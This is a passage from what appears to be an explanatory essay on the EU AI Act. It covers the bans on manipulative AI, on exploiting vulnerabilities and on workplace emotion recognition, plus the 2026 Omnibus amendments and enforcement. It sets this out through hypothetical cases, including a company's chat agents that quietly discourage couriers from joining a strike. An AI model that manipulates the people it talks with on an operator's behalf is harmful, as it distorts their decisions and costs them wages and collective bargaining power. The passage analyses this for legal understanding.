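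A researcher might also avoid the ban altogether, because the Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The guidelines give research on how people respond to deceptive AI as an example. A European university could perhaps repeat something like the Zurich experiment under this exemption, though data protection law and ordinary research ethics standards would still apply.

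### Small losses in large groups

The chat agents are the hardest case, because the harm may be large for the group but small for each member. If Marta's company wrongly took €20 a week from each courier, and its agents kept them from organising, each would lose €1,040 a year, which is probably significant for a courier. If it took €1 a week from each of 10,000 couriers, it would gain €520,000 a year, but each courier would lose only €52.

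The European Commission considers the number of people affected, but it also wants the effect on individuals to be material and significant in every case. On that reading, the ban wouldn't cover the smaller deduction, however much money the company made. The Act itself refers to significant harm to a "group of persons", so a court could decide that a failed strike harms the couriers collectively. The guidelines mostly describe harms to individuals, such as injury, depression and lost savings, and treat harm to society as a possible addition.

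They also tell authorities to consider how a technique affects an average member of the targeted group. This test works well enough for a fake majority, which misleads everyone who sees it, but it works badly for the agents that made a strike lose 100 of its 1,000 supporters, because the average courier was going to stay at home anyway. When the manipulation is personalised, authorities can consider particular individuals instead, but they would then have to identify one of the 100 supporters the strike lost.

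A second ban covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator must still show the distortion and the significant harm, but not that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission says that grievances and loneliness don't count as vulnerabilities under this rule because anybody can experience them, though they are often the reason for trying to calm these groups. Some couriers might still qualify because debt, temporary unemployment and migration status can count, but being drunk on Stratumseind presumably wouldn't. Exploiting a grievance could still break the general ban on manipulation if all four of its conditions were met.

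### Emotion recognition, but not from text

The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This ban clearly seems to apply to the couriers' chat. The European Commission reads "workplace" to include virtual spaces and contractors, and it doesn't accept general monitoring of stress or well-being as a medical or safety reason.

But according to the guidelines, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices, gestures and ways of typing. If Marta types her complaint, the company's software is allowed to label her "angry" based on the words she wrote. The company would break the law if the software inferred her anger from how she struck the keys, or from her tone in a voice message.

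The same distinction applies to software for teams. The European Commission considers it illegal to use voices and images to monitor the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even to prevent conflict. GremoBot, which scored a team's mood from its Slack messages, would be outside this ban.

The distinction between text and biometric data has some merit, because people choose their words more deliberately than their expressions. But the Act singles out workplaces mainly because employers have power over their staff, and they have the same power when a system analyses what staff write. The wording of the ban also doesn't mention biometric data. The European Commission takes that limit from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", for consistency, and a court might disagree.

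In the street, the rules on emotion recognition depend on whether a system infers the emotions of particular people. Under the guidelines, a crowd-control system that analyses the general noise and mood level of a place doesn't do so. CityPulse, which blurred faces and used microphones, seems to have been this kind of system, so the rules wouldn't apply to it, much as Galič thought data protection law didn't. Software that counted angry faces would infer individuals' emotions. It would normally still be legal outside workplaces and schools, but it would count as high-risk and face extra requirements. Stratumseind is also a workplace for bar staff. The European Commission wants operators to take precautions against screening staff, but accepts that software meant for the public will sometimes read staff emotions too.

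### Amendments and enforcement

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a June press release, describes the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the changes delay some compliance requirements and simplify smaller organisations' obligations. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says Brussels has only bought itself time.

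The Omnibus also added a ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It does not concern steering a group's mood. The Commission's web page *AI Act* still lists the earlier bans on manipulation, on exploiting vulnerabilities, and on emotion recognition at work and in education.

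National market surveillance authorities enforce these bans. They can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a city might not be fined for something that would cost a company millions.

Anyone with grounds to think somebody has broken the law can complain, even if the system didn't affect them. This is useful when members of a group can't tell what a system did to them. A couriers' union could complain about the chat agents without first finding a courier who would otherwise have gone on strike. The authority would still need evidence that the agents had distorted people's decisions and were likely to cause significant harm.
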